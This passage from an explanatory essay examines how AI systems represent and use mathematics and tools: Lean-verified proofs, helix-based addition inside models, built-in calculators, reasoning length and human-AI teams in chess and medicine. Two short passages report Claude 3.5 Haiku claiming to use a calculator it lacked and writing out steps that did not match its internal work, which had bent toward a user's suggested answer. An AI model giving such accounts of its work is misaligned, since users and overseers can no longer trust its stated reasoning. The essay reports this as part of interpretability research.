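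OpenAI supplied formal versions of these proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own exact language. Nobody has to understand the argument for Lean to check it, but someone has to make sure that the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about. Four days after OpenAI released several hundred results in October, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that 42% had a complete Lean proof and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Maier compared the formal statement of the November theorem with the one in the paper and found that the formal version covers only methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the paper's version also allows division. This hardly matters for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that one can usually remove the divisions without changing it,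 but a reader needs to know Strassen's result to see that the difference is harmless.

People also had trouble seeing what was in the output. To reach its main result, the November paper proves that checking whether all the items in a list are different takes more than a fixed number of steps per item. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that this solved a problem open since the 1970s and that nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians read the proof.

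Computer scientists usually pose that problem for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations, but OpenAI's formal proof is about a different kind of network. The website Go Check Yourself therefore had to write another formal proof to carry the result from one to the other, as it describes in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). So a paper that a machine had already checked still needed work at all three steps of translation.

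### What four weeks of digestion produced

The October proof is only 13 pages long, but it is hard to learn from. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of reusable ideas from OpenAI's release, describes it as non-constructive, meaning that it proves fast methods exist without producing one. Outsiders then published two explicit methods. Shpilka (2026) included one in an explanation of the proof, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, on 27 October. Three days later, Pass (2026) published another in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, along with a much more elementary proof.

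Pass took one device from OpenAI's proof, generalised it and gave it a name, "polynomial packing". A small example shows how it works. Suppose someone wants to multiply a number *A* by *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃. Pass combines the last three into two expressions with a variable *z*:

*E*₁ = *P*₁ − *zP*₂
*E*₂ = *P*₂ − *zP*₃

Multiplying each by *A*, and then adding the first result to *z* times the second, makes the terms with *P*₂ cancel:

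*AE*₁ + *zAE*₂ = *AP*₁ − *z*²*AP*₃

The sum has no term in *z*, so there is room to slip in a fourth product. Two multiplications then give four products. In this tiny case nothing is saved, because *E*₁ and *E*₂ contain two numbers each and take twice as long to multiply. But in general the method gets *c* + 2 products from *c* multiplications, and the extra length matters less when the expressions are long. Repeating the trick in many variables then gives any exponent above

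(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*)

For *c* = 10 the exponent is 2.367, lower than the best result before OpenAI's, and for *c* = 100 it is 2.261. When *x* is small, log(1 + *x*) is close to *x*, so for large *c* the ratio of logarithms approaches 3/2 and the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. Anyone who follows Pass's argument can see where the strange number comes from, which is hard to do from the original.

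This took four weeks, though surely not of one person's full attention. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took about three hours of computing on average. If a mathematician needs 160 hours to digest a result, finding it takes under 2% of the total time, so finding it instantly would hardly shorten the wait for someone to understand it. But a few people can do this work for everyone else, so a student who starts with Pass's paper does not have to decode the original.

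New results can arrive faster than experts absorb the old ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) described in a blog post, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, how he and his guests were still trying to process one set of AI proofs over dinner on 24 November when the matrix result appeared. He was especially surprised that anyone could prove that ω is greater than 2, which he had expected to be about as hard as the most famous open problem in his field.

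### Using an answer and building on an idea

Someone who only wants to use a result needs very little of this understanding. Maier points out that many methods for analysing networks have running times that depend on ω. A computer scientist can update these running times by replacing ω with 2.25, which takes a minute and doesn't require knowing why the result is true.

Building on the idea behind a result, by contrast, requires understanding that idea. Pass worked out how efficient a packing would have to be for the exponent to reach 2, which required knowing how packings work. A month later, the November theorem ruled such packings out. Anyone who has read Pass can draw that conclusion from the number 9/4 alone, without reading the 111-page proof. The same researcher may therefore need a deep translation of one proof and almost no translation of another.

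In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in them would find new applications, some of them practical, and he saw this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics. But he allowed that people could leave the understanding and the applying to AI as well. If they do, progress will no longer have to wait weeks for people to digest new results. People will still need those weeks if they want to judge the direction of the work, or if a project depends on a person to supply the next idea.

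### Before there is a notation

Chemists and mathematicians could at least start from established notations. In a new domain, somebody must first understand the subject well enough to invent one, which can take decades. In 1848 Louis Pasteur separated the crystals of a salt into two mirror-image forms and concluded that the molecules themselves came in two forms. He could not draw the difference, because nobody knew how the atoms were arranged. In 1874 Jacobus van 't Hoff and Joseph Le Bel independently proposed that the four bonds of a carbon atom point to the corners of a tetrahedron. Emil Fischer introduced his projection, which shows such arrangements in a flat drawing, in 1891, 43 years after Pasteur's discovery.

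For more than half of that time, nobody had the idea that the notation expresses, which is that bonds have fixed directions in space. Drawing skill alone would not have been enough to design the Fischer projection in 1850, because its rule about which bonds point towards the reader makes sense only if that idea is true.

A notation may also exist for a long time before anyone finds its best use. In 1988, 19 years after his first fast method, Strassen published a general framework for comparing problems like matrix multiplication, and OpenAI's October proof relies on it 38 years later. Pass's proof doesn't use the framework, so besides lacking a better notation, mathematicians had missed an idea that they could have written down in an older one.

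A neural network can acquire a representation of a domain without anyone designing it or understanding the domain first. Training adjusts the numbers in the network to improve its output, and they come to reflect useful features of the domain, as AlphaZero's came to reflect human chess concepts. Engineers can then copy the trained network to another computer in minutes, whereas every chemistry student has to learn the Fischer projection separately.

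But a network needs data to learn from. The rules of chess can generate as many games as needed, each with a definite result. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that took experimenters decades to determine. Pasteur's crystals would have given a network very little data. Where data are scarce, machines too may have to wait for experiments. An AI that reasoned from a few observations to a theory would be doing what van 't Hoff did.

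### Asking an AI for a notation

If AI systems understand a domain before people do, people could ask them to design a notation for it. An AI could propose symbols for a new kind of mathematical object, or a display that shows a pattern in a molecule that current drawings don't. This would shorten the delay and give people some of the AI's advantage in a form they can use.

Direct evidence for this is scarce. The closest is Pass's account of his own work. He used OpenAI's Codex extensively to study the October proof and explore possible constructions, and writes that it was "invaluable in exploring definitions and proof approaches". He describes the main ideas and abstractions as his own. This is one expert's report about a field that already has a rich notation, and we can't tell from it how long the work would have taken without help. Still, it suggests that an AI can help with the work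 that comes before a notation settles, when someone has to try out definitions and discard most of them.

AI systems can also do some of the translation between formats. A program called Aristotle turned Pass's result into about 3,600 lines of Lean in a single run. OpenAI's formal version of its own proof is about 20,700 lines, though that includes a good deal of general-purpose material. The translation took Pass almost no effort, but it would take some to confirm that the generated code corresponds to the paper, which he says he has not done.

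Designing a notation for people requires knowing both the subject and what people find easy. The Venn diagrams in Blake and colleagues' experiment were logically correct but helped readers no more than having no diagram. An AI could test many designs on human readers and keep the best, and would probably find a good one faster than past designers, who mostly relied on their own taste. Readers would still have to learn the design. The chemistry students had taken a whole course that used their three notations, yet their answers were close to guesses until they spent time turning a plastic model by hand.

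## What AI systems hold internally and what they get from tools

The case for an AI advantage assumes that the AI has the right representation built in. This is plausible for a specialised network such as AlphaFold. But most people now use language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. Nobody designs the representations inside these models, so researchers have to examine the inside of a trained model to find out what it holds. One of the skills they understand best is adding two small numbers.

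### Adding 36 and 59 inside a network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short numbers, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token to another, and a component called an MLP transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next token.

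Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1, which have six to eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All three models represent a number as a point on a kind of helix. This amounts to marking the number on a ruler and on four dials, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. To add 59 to 36, the model in effect starts with the dial hands at 36 and turns each hand forward by its angle for 59.

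| Dial | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| once every 2 | 0 | 1/2 turn | 1/2 turn | odd |
| once every 5 | 1/5 turn | 4/5 turn | 0 | multiple of 5 |
| once every 10 | 6/10 turn | 9/10 turn | 5/10 turn | ends in 5 |
| once every 100 | 36/100 turn | 59/100 turn | 95/100 turn | 95 or 195 |
| ruler | 36 | 59 | 95 | roughly 95 |

No single dial would be enough. On the slowest dial, which goes round every 100, 94 and 95 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error gives the wrong answer. On the dial that goes round every 10, they are 36 degrees apart, but 85 and 95 have the same position. The ruler is needed to tell 95 from 195, because they have the same position on both dials.

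GPT-J adds the two numbers without writing out any intermediate steps. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token of the problem. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn this into a high score for the token "95".

A network may not use every pattern researchers find in it, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix. They gave the model a problem with a different first number, then replaced its representation of that number with a helix for the original one. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.2 points at the best layer. Putting in the complete original representation raised it by 8.3, so the helix contains most of the information the model needs for addition. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix raised the score by 5.2 points and the complete representation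 by 7.9, so the model probably uses some other structure too.

The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in the models' internal representations of numbers, while the researchers chose the period 100 partly because people count in tens. Addition doesn't require these periods, and a model trained on Babylonian base-60 numerals might well have others. So although the representation is built in, its shape seems to come from the numerals people write.

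Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes addition in a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as closer to a lookup table. One feature activates when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it favours answers that end in 5. Other features track the rough size of the sum. The two accounts are partly compatible, since both separate the last digit from the size. Researchers still disagree about whether such models follow a general method or a collection of rules of thumb.

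Language models' internal arithmetic has limits. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%, though these are small models by current standards. Models can fail to compute harder functions internally at all. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it was using a calculator, though it had none. Anthropic's researchers found no sign of a calculation inside the network and think the model was probably guessing, though their method could have missed one.

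### A calculator inside the model

Yudkowsky imagined an AI in constant contact with its own onboard tools. *IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) implements a small version of this idea by inserting an ordinary calculator into Llama 3.1 after one of its first layers. The calculator follows fixed rules and is not trained. One trained component reads the two numbers and the operation from the model's internal activations and passes them to the calculator as plain digits. Another feeds the result back into the tokens that follow, through adjustable gates that stay nearly shut when the text involves no arithmetic.

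The comparison model was a second copy trained on the same problems, with an equally large add-on but no calculator. The test was a standard set of problems with numbers of up to five digits, such as 324 × 87,332.

| Design | Addition | Multiplication | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights alone | 95% | 22% | none |
| Calculator inside the network | 99% | 99% | a small calculation within the same pass |
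| Calculator as a tool | exact, if the model asks correctly | exact, if the model asks correctly | the model writes a request and waits |

Google's PaLM, which is more than sixty times larger than this Llama model, scored 91% on multiplication without special training. So adding a 17-million-parameter calculator to the 8-billion-parameter Llama helped more here than a huge increase in size.

The calculator's arithmetic is exact, so nearly all of the mistakes in the remaining 1% of cases must come from reading the numbers in or writing the answer out. These translation errors occur even though the tool is inside the network, and they accumulate over long tasks. In a job with 100 multiplications, 99% accuracy on each leaves only a 37% chance that all are right.

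Dietz and Klakow argue, without giving timings, that a built-in calculator is faster than a tool call because the data never leave the graphics chip and the model doesn't have to write a request. But the calculator does only arithmetic, and only on numbers up to a length fixed in advance, in this case ten digits. Ten digits is enough for most needs (in one standard set of mathematics problems, 99% of the numbers have four digits or fewer), but a model that can call tools can use any program, including new ones. Dietz and Klakow suggest that a lookup table could replace the calculator, so that a model could consult a database without generating text. The natural next step would be a general-purpose computer inside the network, which would remove much of the distinction between having a tool and having a skill.

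### Facts in the weights and facts in a database

An AI may be better off keeping plain facts in an external store. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) shows this with invented people, each with a birthplace, a birth date, an address and an occupation. The 7 possible birthplaces, 16,800 dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations give about 2.5 billion combinations for each person, so specifying one takes 31.2 bits.

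The limit on memory follows from counting. A model with *P* parameters of *b* bits each has at most 2^(*bP*) possible settings. If it has to be able to learn any set of facts about *N* people, every possible set needs a setting of its own, so

*bP* ≥ 31.2 × *N*

Earlier experiments suggest that language models store about 2 bits per parameter in practice. At that rate, storing the four facts about each person would take at least about 16 parameters, or 4 per fact. Houliston and colleagues trained small models from scratch and found that they needed about 8 parameters per fact, plus a fixed 5,000 or so. If that rate held, storing the four facts for eight billion people would take about 260 billion parameters.

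A model that can query a database doesn't have to store the facts in its parameters. It only has to recognise which attribute the question is about, write a request that includes the person's name, and copy out the answer. Houliston and colleagues prove that an eight-layer network can do this for any number of people, with a number of parameters that depends on how many attributes there are but not on how many names.

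Models learned to query the database only when training included more than about 1,000 facts. With fewer, models that had access to the database memorised the answers anyway, and on a new database they did worse than a model that gives the same answer for everybody. Once models had learned to query, more facts required no more parameters.

When Houliston and colleagues trained existing models to memorise up to 50,000 new facts, the models also got worse at an unrelated task, choosing a plausible ending for a sentence. Small models declined most, and larger ones declined beyond about 10,000 facts. Models that learned to use the database scored almost the same as before, and they learned to use it in fewer than 20 training steps. The title of the 2026 version of the work states its conclusion, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.

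*Pre-Training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes language models trained from the start to look up facts in a database. The training doesn't reward them for predicting facts they could look up, which reduces the pressure to memorise those facts. The models perform comparably to much larger ones on standard tests, and someone can correct a fact by editing the database.

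The theorem applies to facts with no pattern. When Houliston and colleagues gave members of the same family the same birthplace, address and occupation, the models needed fewer parameters to store everyone's details. The modules Yudkowsky describes depend on such regularities. The bond angles in one protein help a model a good deal in predicting those in another, whereas one person's birth date doesn't help it predict the next person's. Weights are therefore much better suited to storing a domain's structure than a telephone directory.

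Arithmetic falls somewhere in between. *T1* (2025) proves that a tool for checking whether *a* + *b* = *c* removes the need to memorise a table of sums, which would have a million combinations of *a*, *b* and *c* for numbers from 0 to 99. But a model with working dials doesn't need the table either, at least for numbers of the size it has learned.

Working memory has the same kind of limit. Recurrent language models read a text one token at a time and keep only a fixed-size summary. If the summary holds 1,000 bits, the model can't repeat back an arbitrary 2,000-bit string, however well it is trained. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses when tools let such a model compute things it otherwise couldn't. An obvious candidate is an external memory that the model can write to and read from. Turing's man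 with paper and pencil is similarly limited without the paper, since he has only as many states as his head can hold.

### What a tool call costs a model

A tool call takes time and uses up some of a model's context, the text it can take into account at once. In Houliston and colleagues' example, the request for one birth date is about 90 characters, or perhaps 25 tokens, and the answer is fewer than 40 characters. If a model writes 100 tokens a second and the database replies in a tenth of a second, the call takes about 0.35 seconds, while a model that holds the date internally can write the answer in about 0.1 seconds.

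On these assumptions, the model is a few times faster than a person who has to click to see a detail (1 to 1.5 seconds), but not much faster than one who has it in plain view (half a second).

Context also becomes a problem when a model makes many tool calls in a row. Fetching the chemist's 10,000 scores in separate calls would take a model about an hour, compared with 3.5 hours of clicking, but the requests and replies would fill about 300,000 tokens. Both the model and the chemist would do much better to have a program find the highest score.

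Copying a tool's output is another possible source of errors. In the opening illustration of Houliston and colleagues' paper, the database returns a birth date in 1998, but the model's answer gives 1988. This is presumably a misprint by the researchers, but a recorder on a ship's bridge might make the same kind of slip.

A model also needs information about which tools exist. Developers usually put a description of each tool into the context, but at 200 tokens per description, a thousand tools would take up 200,000 tokens before the work began. *TInR* (2026) discusses two remedies. One is to search for the few relevant descriptions before each task. The other is to train knowledge of how to use the tools into the model, while the tools themselves stay external, much as a chemist eventually learns the commands of a simulation program and stops opening the manual.

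Tools may also affect how well a model reasons. Megagon's *does using tools make ai less reliable at reasoning* reports on a study in which tools raised the accuracy of models' final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points. But when judges compared the reasoning, they preferred that of models without tools up to 41.5% more often. Models with tools tended to accept a tool's output as correct and skip the justification.

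### Written steps, code and proofs

Language models can also work things out in writing before they answer, and current models do this a great deal. The written steps are hard to classify as built-in or external. The model produces them itself and can refer to any of them immediately. But they are strings of symbols, mostly in languages and notations that people invented, and the model has to write them one token at a time, much as a person writes on paper.

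A language model can write down much less information than it holds internally. At each token, Llama 3.1 has a list of 4,096 numbers in every layer, but it can write only one of about 128,000 possible tokens, which carries at most 17 bits. Dietz and Klakow cite this limit as a reason for keeping a calculation inside the network.

Even so, written steps help a lot with some tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models, without tools, on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answers every question four times. The main score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers in a group right.

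On the test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrote an average of 29 tokens of reasoning per question at its low setting and 6,616 at its high setting. Its score on mathematical and rule-following tasks, such as sorting a list or reversing a string, rose from 55.1% at the low setting to 97.5% at the high one. Much of the system's reliability on these tasks therefore comes from working through the steps in writing, as a clerk would.

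Models vary widely in how much reasoning they write. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on the test, averaged 204 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen averaged 13,775. At 100 tokens a second, Astra would take about two seconds and Hydrogen more than two minutes. The companies count tokens differently, so the comparison is rough. People typically took about a minute.

The steps a model writes out are not always the ones it used to reach its answer. In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the same cosine and multiply it by five, and the user mentioned having got 4 by hand. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but internally it had worked backwards from the 4 to an intermediate value of 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by five. When the problem used the square root of 0.64, which the model could calculate, the written steps matched its internal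 computation.

Code and formal proofs are stricter than prose because a separate program runs or checks them. A model can write a plausible paragraph about a simulation it never ran, but a script either produces an output or fails. Lean rejects a proof with a missing step, however confident the model is. Kelly and colleagues open their paper with two recent examples: formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, and a Lean version of a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. An AI that could always recognise a valid proof on its own would need Lean only to convince others. The systems that produced the mathematics of autumn 2026 relied heavily on Lean and on a mathematical language that people had developed over centuries.

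### Why extra reasoning did little for pictures

Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures. On the questions that Kelly and colleagues class as vision, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 66.8% at the low setting and 69.9% at the high one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Across all 18 models, about 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

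People showed the opposite pattern. In the larger set from which the final questions came, people working alone with pen and paper did best on vision questions (84% right) and worst on mathematical ones (76%). Most of their mistakes were careless, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence.

A person can see the mugs and the steam, but the model writes thousands of tokens about them and still gets the count wrong. This may suggest that step-by-step work cannot replace a missing perceptual ability, which would follow from Yudkowsky's argument about the blind painter with the roles of people and machines reversed.

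But the clerk with unlimited paper could count the mugs if given the colour of every dot in the picture, whereas a typical model converts the picture into a fixed set of numbers before it starts to reason. If the conversion loses a wisp of steam, reasoning cannot recover it. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the picture and the model's version of it may not even be informationally equivalent. A person who is unsure looks again, and a model with tools could enlarge part of the image, but the test did not allow tools.

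Lost information can't be the whole explanation, though. If a detail were gone, a model should fail the same question in much the same way every time. But across all kinds of questions, only about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts. The model sometimes got the others right, so the information must often have been there in some form. Also, 173 of the 303 counting errors were near misses, such as a count that was off by one.

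The choice of questions also matters, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of a group of earlier models had answered wrongly. They generated most of the pictures with AI, which can leave odd details. About 58% of the questions include a picture, so even evenly spread mistakes would have fallen mostly on questions with pictures. A language model sorted the mistakes into types, though a second model attributed nearly the same share, 72%, to perception.

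Other tests give mixed evidence about how deep the problem goes. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes 518 visual questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly. Eleven strong models all got 261 of these right, and only two questions were missed by nine or more models. That looks more like scattered weaknesses than an ability that machines lack. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), however, 16% of the 2,876 questions were never answered correctly by any of the eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra was added. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models on tasks that call for visual intuition and attributed 53% of failures to perception, 41% to not inferring something the picture only implies, and 5% to abstract reasoning.

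The best evidence that perception is a separate ability may be the difference between successive models in Kelly and colleagues' results.

| Model | Vision score | Average tokens of reasoning, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.9% | 382 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 90.2% | 204 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.5% | 4,665 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62.4% | 2,951 |

In both pairs, the newer model did far better on vision while writing less. The most likely explanation is that the newer networks take in more of the picture to begin with, since the improvement didn't come from more reasoning. If so, more reasoning was a poor substitute for a better built-in representation, at least without tools, but developers could close the gap quickly.

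## Measured comparisons of people with tools and machines alone

The most direct way to measure how much tools can reduce an AI's advantage is to give people and machines the same task. A fair test has three arms: people working alone, a machine working alone, and people working with a tool. All three need the same problems, information and time limit. The people working alone provide a baseline for judging whether the tool helped, and the machine working alone is needed to check whether a good result from people with the tool was entirely the machine's work.

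In most recent experiments, the person's tool is the rival machine itself. This changes the question. Someone with a molecular display has to beat an AI by using the display well, but someone who has the AI can copy its answer and do exactly as well, apart from the time it takes to copy. The two results differ only where the person overrules the machine:

team's accuracy − machine's accuracy = *q* × (*h* − *m*)

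Here *q* is the share of cases in which the person overrules the machine, *h* is how often the person is right in those cases, and *m* is how often the machine would have been right in them. Suppose a machine gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and a person overrules it in 100. If the person is right in 60 of these and the machine would have been right in 40, the team gets 920 right. If the machine would have been right in 80, the team gets only 880. So a person can improve on a machine that is much better overall, but only if the person is right more often than the machine in the cases where the person overrules it.

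### Two amateurs and three computers

Chess has the longest record of contests that pit people with tools against machines alone. In freestyle chess, players may use any help they like during the game, including chess programs, called engines. A centaur is a human player with an engine. The best-known freestyle tournament took place online in 2005, when engines were already about as strong as the best grandmasters.

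ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two versions of Hydra, a chess computer with special hardware, entered the PAL/CSS Freestyle tournament, one running on 16 processors and the other on 32. Both were eliminated before the quarter-finals. When four players were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that the strongest chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. Four days later, two amateurs from New Hampshire, using three ordinary computers and four engines, won the final 2½ to 1½ against a team led by a Russian grandmaster. Steven Cramton had a US rating of 1685 and Zackary Stephen had one of 1398, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005).

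Ratings stand in for the missing arm, people alone. A player rated *D* points below an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

points per game. Some of the grandmasters in the tournament were about 1,000 points stronger than the winners, who would have expected about one point in 317 games without their computers. The engines therefore did most of the work, but the grandmasters had engines too. The amateurs seem to have been better at using them. A four-game match is weak evidence of that, though they had also come first in the qualifying stage.

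More computers did not always help. A player quoted in ChessBase's *Eleven qualify for main freestyle tournament* had a partner who ran between eight machines, typing in moves. The player thought one engine left running would probably have done better.

### The human contribution shrinks

At the sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle chess tournament, in 2007, the engine Rybka played without human help on 32 processors and came first in the stage before the final (Arno Nickel, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). But centaurs, people playing with the help of engines, took the top four places in the final, and the winning team included Rybka's author. Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, credits the centaurs' prepared openings (*Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*).

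In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the moves of people playing with engines to those of engines alone. He used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances from 2005–2008 and about as many by engines alone. Of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choices, 85 were freestyle. But the freestyle players' average error was slightly larger than the engines'. Some of the engines had more time per move, so the comparison is not quite fair to the freestyle players.

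*The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports 96 games between centaurs and engines. The centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, scoring 55.7%. They played White, which moves first, in 54 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with equal numbers of each they would have scored about 54%. Chance alone could easily shift the score over 96 such games by three points, so the human contribution was probably real but small.

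A position from the same event shows how people could both help and fail. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had a winning check with his queen. Several engines rated it as no better than a draw, and after three and a half minutes he trusted them and exchanged queens. Nickel later found that the engine Houdini needed 80 minutes to rank the check first, while Stockfish needed three. If someone plays the check and the next few obvious moves on the board, Stockfish finds the key rook sacrifice in about half a minute. A person with a hunch could therefore greatly shorten an engine's search by choosing which moves it examines.

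By 2017, it hardly mattered whether a chess engine played alone or with a human partner, a pairing called a centaur. TalkChess' *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* includes one participant's estimates of how well everyone played over 20 rounds, excluding results decided by mouse slips and lost connections. Among those who played nearly every round the same way, either as an engine or as a centaur, the top two were engines, at 2600 and 2594, and the next three were centaurs, at 2589, 2588 and 2587. An 11-point lead corresponds to a score of 51.6%. With 89% of games drawn, detecting that difference would take about 440 games between two players, and these had played 20 each. In TalkChess' *$20,000 ICUC*, a participant called playing as a centaur "more a question of style than one of strength". Another warned that human slips would otherwise decide the tournament.

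In centaur chess, a person used to choose between the engines when they disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now makes that choice.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) paired a superhuman chess engine with a weaker network that imitates human players, and had a selector choose whose move to play. A perfect selector would have gained a lot from the network, whose move was better in many positions (*h* > *m* in the formula), but expert chess knowledge identified only a small part of those positions.

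### Five days for a move

Correspondence chess players have days to think and may consult engines throughout. In the 32nd world championship final, which began in 2020, they had 50 days for every ten moves. Players in a 60-move game at the 2014 freestyle event had about 105 seconds a move, so the correspondence players had roughly 4,000 times as long per move. The Correspondence Chess League of America lists the results of the finals.

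| Final | Games drawn |
|---|---|
| 25th | 75% |
| 26th | 82% |
| 27th | 88% |
| 28th | 85% |
| 29th | 90% |
| 30th | 93% |
| 31st | 89% |
| 32nd | 88% |

The draw rate for the 32nd final is low because one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. The other players drew 116 of their 120 games against each other, or 97%. Jon Edwards of the United States won the title on tie-breaks with two wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

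Edwards does not think the best computers simply won. He said in *Human champion of computer chess* (2023) that his new opening moves and long manoeuvres were "human inspired and directed", and that he used computers to check them. He thinks engines are weak at long-term plans in positions where the pawns are locked. But *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how little room is left for human contributions. In one game of the final, he manoeuvred for 37 moves to make his opponent advance a pawn by one square. Forcing the next advance would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed a player to claim a draw. He tried something else, and the game ended in a draw. When he had modern engines check the games he was proudest of from earlier decades, they found serious errors in almost all of them.

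Nickel (2025) writes in *Not all draws are the same* that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments are drawn. At that rate, a 78-game tournament would have one or two decisive games. Nickel organised a tournament of that size to test a new scoring system, which gives three points to a player who finishes a drawn game with more material and one point to the opponent.

Whether a person's help improves on a chess engine alone therefore depends on the time allowed. At one or two minutes a move, people lose time operating their computers, while an engine on its own keeps calculating during the opponent's turn. The engine can also save time in the opening. In the 2014 event, players received 15 seconds for every move they made, so an engine that played 20 moves instantly from a stored opening book gained five minutes. With more time, people can operate their computers and still explore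 a promising line. With days per move, the time spent operating computers hardly matters, but everyone analyses so deeply that almost every game is a draw. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two nearly perfect players will draw even if one is better. A draw rate of 98% means that a person's help rarely changes the result, though it might matter in a harder game.

### A hundred experiments before the newest models

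*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest comparison outside chess. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which tested people alone, AI alone and the two together, as a fair test requires. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, so very few used chatbots.

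The averages below use the usual spread between individual results as the unit.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of people and AI alone | −0.23 |
| the same, for decision tasks | −0.27 |
| the same, for creation tasks | +0.19 |
| the same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| the same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |

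People usually did better with AI than without it, but the team usually did worse than the better partner alone. If results follow a bell curve, a difference of −0.23 standard deviations puts the average team below about 59% of the better partner's results. Thomas Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be quite a bit better. The comparison is slightly biased against the teams, because when people and AI are about equally good, which one looks better depends partly on chance. With 50 people in an arm, this should account for less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

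In a decision task, a person chooses from a fixed set of answers. In one experiment, which asked whether hotel reviews were fake, AI alone was right about 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. People evidently overruled the AI too often. With photographs of birds, AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task seem better at telling when the AI is wrong.

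In a creation task, such as writing a text, the person and the AI can do different parts of the work, and neither has to overrule the other. The gain of 0.19 could be due to chance, because only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. But results were significantly better for creation tasks than for decision tasks, and much of what people now do with AI is creation.

### Patients, programmers and reviewers

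Later trials have used language models. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Each person used either one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of help |
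|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with the models did no better than the group without them. They often typed in only some of the symptoms, and when a model did mention the right condition, they often failed to pick it out from its other suggestions. The models tested alone received the complete description, so the two arms did not have the same information. The trial therefore largely measured what was lost when people described the symptoms and interpreted the models' replies. The models are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions, but it would still depend on the user's answers.

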